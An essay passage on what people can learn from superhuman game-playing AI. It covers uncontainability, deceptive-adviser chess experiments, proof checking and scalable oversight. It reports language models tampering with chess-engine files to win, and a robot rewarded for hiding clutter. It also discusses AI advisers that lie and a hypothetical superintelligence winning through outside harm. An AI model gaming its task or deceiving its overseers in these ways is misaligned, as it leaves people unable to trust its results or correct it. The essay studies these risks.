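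The order of these explanations is based on a few cases, and several of the explanations operate together. Professional Go combines shared ideas, checking, questioning and motive, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them were missing.

### When the rules are known

Other superhuman AI systems may lack several of these advantages. A distinction made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, helps show which ones matter. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can do. A novice can't imagine every move a chess engine might play, but can be sure that it won't knock over the board.

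Some unpredictability comes with superior skill, because anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making that move. But Yudkowsky notes that a program can also be unpredictable without being better, if it searches among strategies that people find hard to think of. The ring attacker, which played like a novice and beat KataGo, is a good example.

In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people don't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing a plan of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person could see why bringing in cold river water would help, but the plan would mean nothing to them, because the machine depends on relations between pressure and temperature that nobody had discovered. In a companion entry, *strong uncontainability*, Yudkowsky's test is whether people who were told the exact strategy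 would still not expect it to work until they learned the background facts.

All the rules of chess and Go are known. Whether AlphaGo's move 37 was good depends only on rules that a child can learn in an afternoon. The professionals who laughed at the move had missed some of its consequences, but they could start working those out from the board the same day. Superhuman play in these games is therefore uncontainable only in the weaker sense that people may fail to foresee a move but can study its consequences once they see it.

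The distinction between an unknown law and a remote consequence of known rules is less sharp than the air conditioner example suggests. A 545-move win follows from the rules, but a person who saw only its first move would have no reason to expect it to work and couldn't work out the consequences by hand. For that person, a consequence too remote to calculate is not much better than an unknown law. In practice, though, a computer can calculate the consequence from the rules, while discovering a law requires studying the world.

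Yudkowsky gives arguments on both sides about domains outside games. People in the eleventh century could not have anticipated twenty-first-century technology, though they were the same species as us, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Human psychology in particular is complicated, and discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising. On the other side, people know some domains very well. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

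A related entry, *rich domain*, ranks domains from tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe is at the bottom when considered only as a set of rules, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw. But tic-tac-toe played in the real world ranks above Go, because a sufficiently capable program might get onto the Internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

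In Yudkowsky's *real is rich*, a superintelligence told to win at chess looks for ways to win outside the game. KataGo has no such options because it can only choose a point on the board, but newer systems do. When testers let language models play a strong chess engine through a computer's command line, o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 often judged that they couldn't win and tampered with the game's files or software instead. A grandmaster who studied only their chess moves would have missed the tampering.

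### Advice from liars

Go players assume that their engine is not trying to make them lose. In 2023 members of the forum LessWrong tested what happens when a player cannot assume this about advisers. Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first game. Alex, a weak player, faced a computer opponent and could consult three stronger players. Zane was honest, while Adam and aphyer wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest, but not who was giving it. Zane estimated US Chess Federation ratings of 800 to 900 for Alex, 1500 to 1600 for the advisers and 1200 to 1300 for the opponent.

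Alex won after about two and a half hours. When he had to say who had been honest, he gave a 70 per cent probability that it was aphyer, who was one of the liars.

Neither the lies nor the honest advice had the intended effect. At move 21 Zane recommended an active queen move, which aphyer also thought was best. To put Alex off, aphyer pretended to fear that the queen might get trapped. Alex played a quieter move, and an engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved him from a serious mistake. At move 30 Zane correctly recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but Alex refused because a sacrifice looked like a trick when his advisers might be lying.

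Alex paid more attention to the moves than to the advisers. He found it easier to judge whether a suggested move improved his position than to find a good move himself, and noticed that he was playing better than usual. He doubted that this would work against much stronger advisers. He had also been lucky. Aphyer had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him late, but the computer played so badly that aphyer never got the chance.

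Max, who was new to chess, lost the second game. His advisers were rated about 1900 on a chess website. At move 22, one of the liars urged him to take a rook in the corner, which exposed his queen to capture. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook. The advisers had found that he couldn't follow lines of more than a move or two, so they mostly argued from general principles, which the liars could quote as easily as the honest adviser.

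Two games can't establish that the larger gap in skill explains the different results. Max was also confused about chess notation and did not realise that there were two liars. But another player, in Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023), failed under calmer conditions. Willis wrote the answers of two imaginary AI advisers. The honest one recommended a pawn move that an engine rates at +2, and the deceptive one recommended a pawn move rated at −2. The player questioned both at length and pretended that he would ignore them to see how they would react. He then chose the deceptive adviser with 75 per cent confidence.

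The player had asked mostly about the wrong reply, a knight move by Black. He accepted the deceptive adviser's claim that a pawn capture didn't work for Black, and never asked the honest adviser about it. When he looked at the position with Stockfish after the test, he still couldn't see why Black was winning six moves into the line. So a player can check advice carefully and still be wrong if he needs help to find the refutation and doesn't know whom to trust.

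Professionals who use KataGo have a much easier task, because the program that recommends a move also shows them the best reply to it. Its training rewards accurate evaluations and good moves, and doesn't reward deceiving the user. Its evaluations can still mislead users when they are wrong, as they were for ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Trust before understanding

A computer-checked proof protects the reader even from an adviser who lies. The author writes the proof in a formal language in which every line must follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, and a small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. AlphaProof, which Dean lists among the descendants of AlphaGo, uses this method for olympiad mathematics problems.

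To rely on a machine-checked proof, a reader has to trust the checking program and make sure that the theorem says what it is meant to say, but doesn't have to understand the proof. Mathematicians can use the result at once, even if they find the idea behind it only later or never. Chess players can rely on a win in an endgame database in the same way. But nobody can prove KataGo's evaluation of a Go opening, and players trust it because KataGo wins.

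A proof guarantees only the property stated in its theorem. Suppose an AI system writes a program that sorts lists and a checked proof that the output is always in the right order. The program might also send a copy of every list to a stranger, and the proof would still be valid. Engineers could add a condition that forbids this, if they thought of it. For a task such as advising a government or running a company, nobody knows how to write down all the conditions that matter.

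### What other tasks lack

Four features of board games made it possible to learn from engines safely, and they are not equally common elsewhere.

| | Go with KataGo | A computer-checked proof | A long-term economic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Clear result | One side wins | The proof passes or fails | People may dispute it for decades |
| Cheap replay | Thousands of games | Anyone can run the check again | No second attempt under the same conditions |
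| Adviser with a motive to mislead | None | Makes no difference to the check | Possible |

The record of chess and Go arguably applies to much more than games. Methods descended from AlphaGo have improved the layout of computer chips and found faster routines for sorting and for multiplying matrices. Dean puts the gains at 5 to 30 per cent. In all of these tasks, people can measure whether a solution is better before they know why it works. Dharna and colleagues also mention physics experiments, proposed by a program, that scientists first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. AlphaGo Zero arrived at human joseki without human games, so an AI system that studies nature may well arrive at many concepts that scientists already use. A language model can also discuss its suggestions in words, which no Go engine can do.

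The first argument against expecting the same outside games is that winning is exactly what a player wants, while a measurable target elsewhere may be only a rough substitute for what people want. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and learns to hide things in the wrong cupboards. Its owner can understand the trick, but only after looking inside the cupboards. An AI system that talks is also harder to trust than one that shows a number, because it can give a persuasive reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

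Being able to replay a position may be the hardest feature to do without. During the Deception Chess experiments, participants pointed out that the advisers could play the position out against each other, and that a lying adviser could win only by making good moves. Zane did not allow this because the experiment was meant to represent people deciding whether to follow an AI system's plan for making a more powerful AI safe, and those people could not safely try the plan first.

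Many AI companies hope to oversee their strongest systems without fully understanding them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes proposals in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones, which then help to oversee still stronger ones. The evidence from Go is somewhat encouraging, because a program with a novice's rank found a flaw in KataGo that the world's best players had missed. But the program's makers could run as many games as they needed against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and every game ended in a win or a loss. An overseer judging a plan that will take twenty years to succeed or fail has neither advantage.
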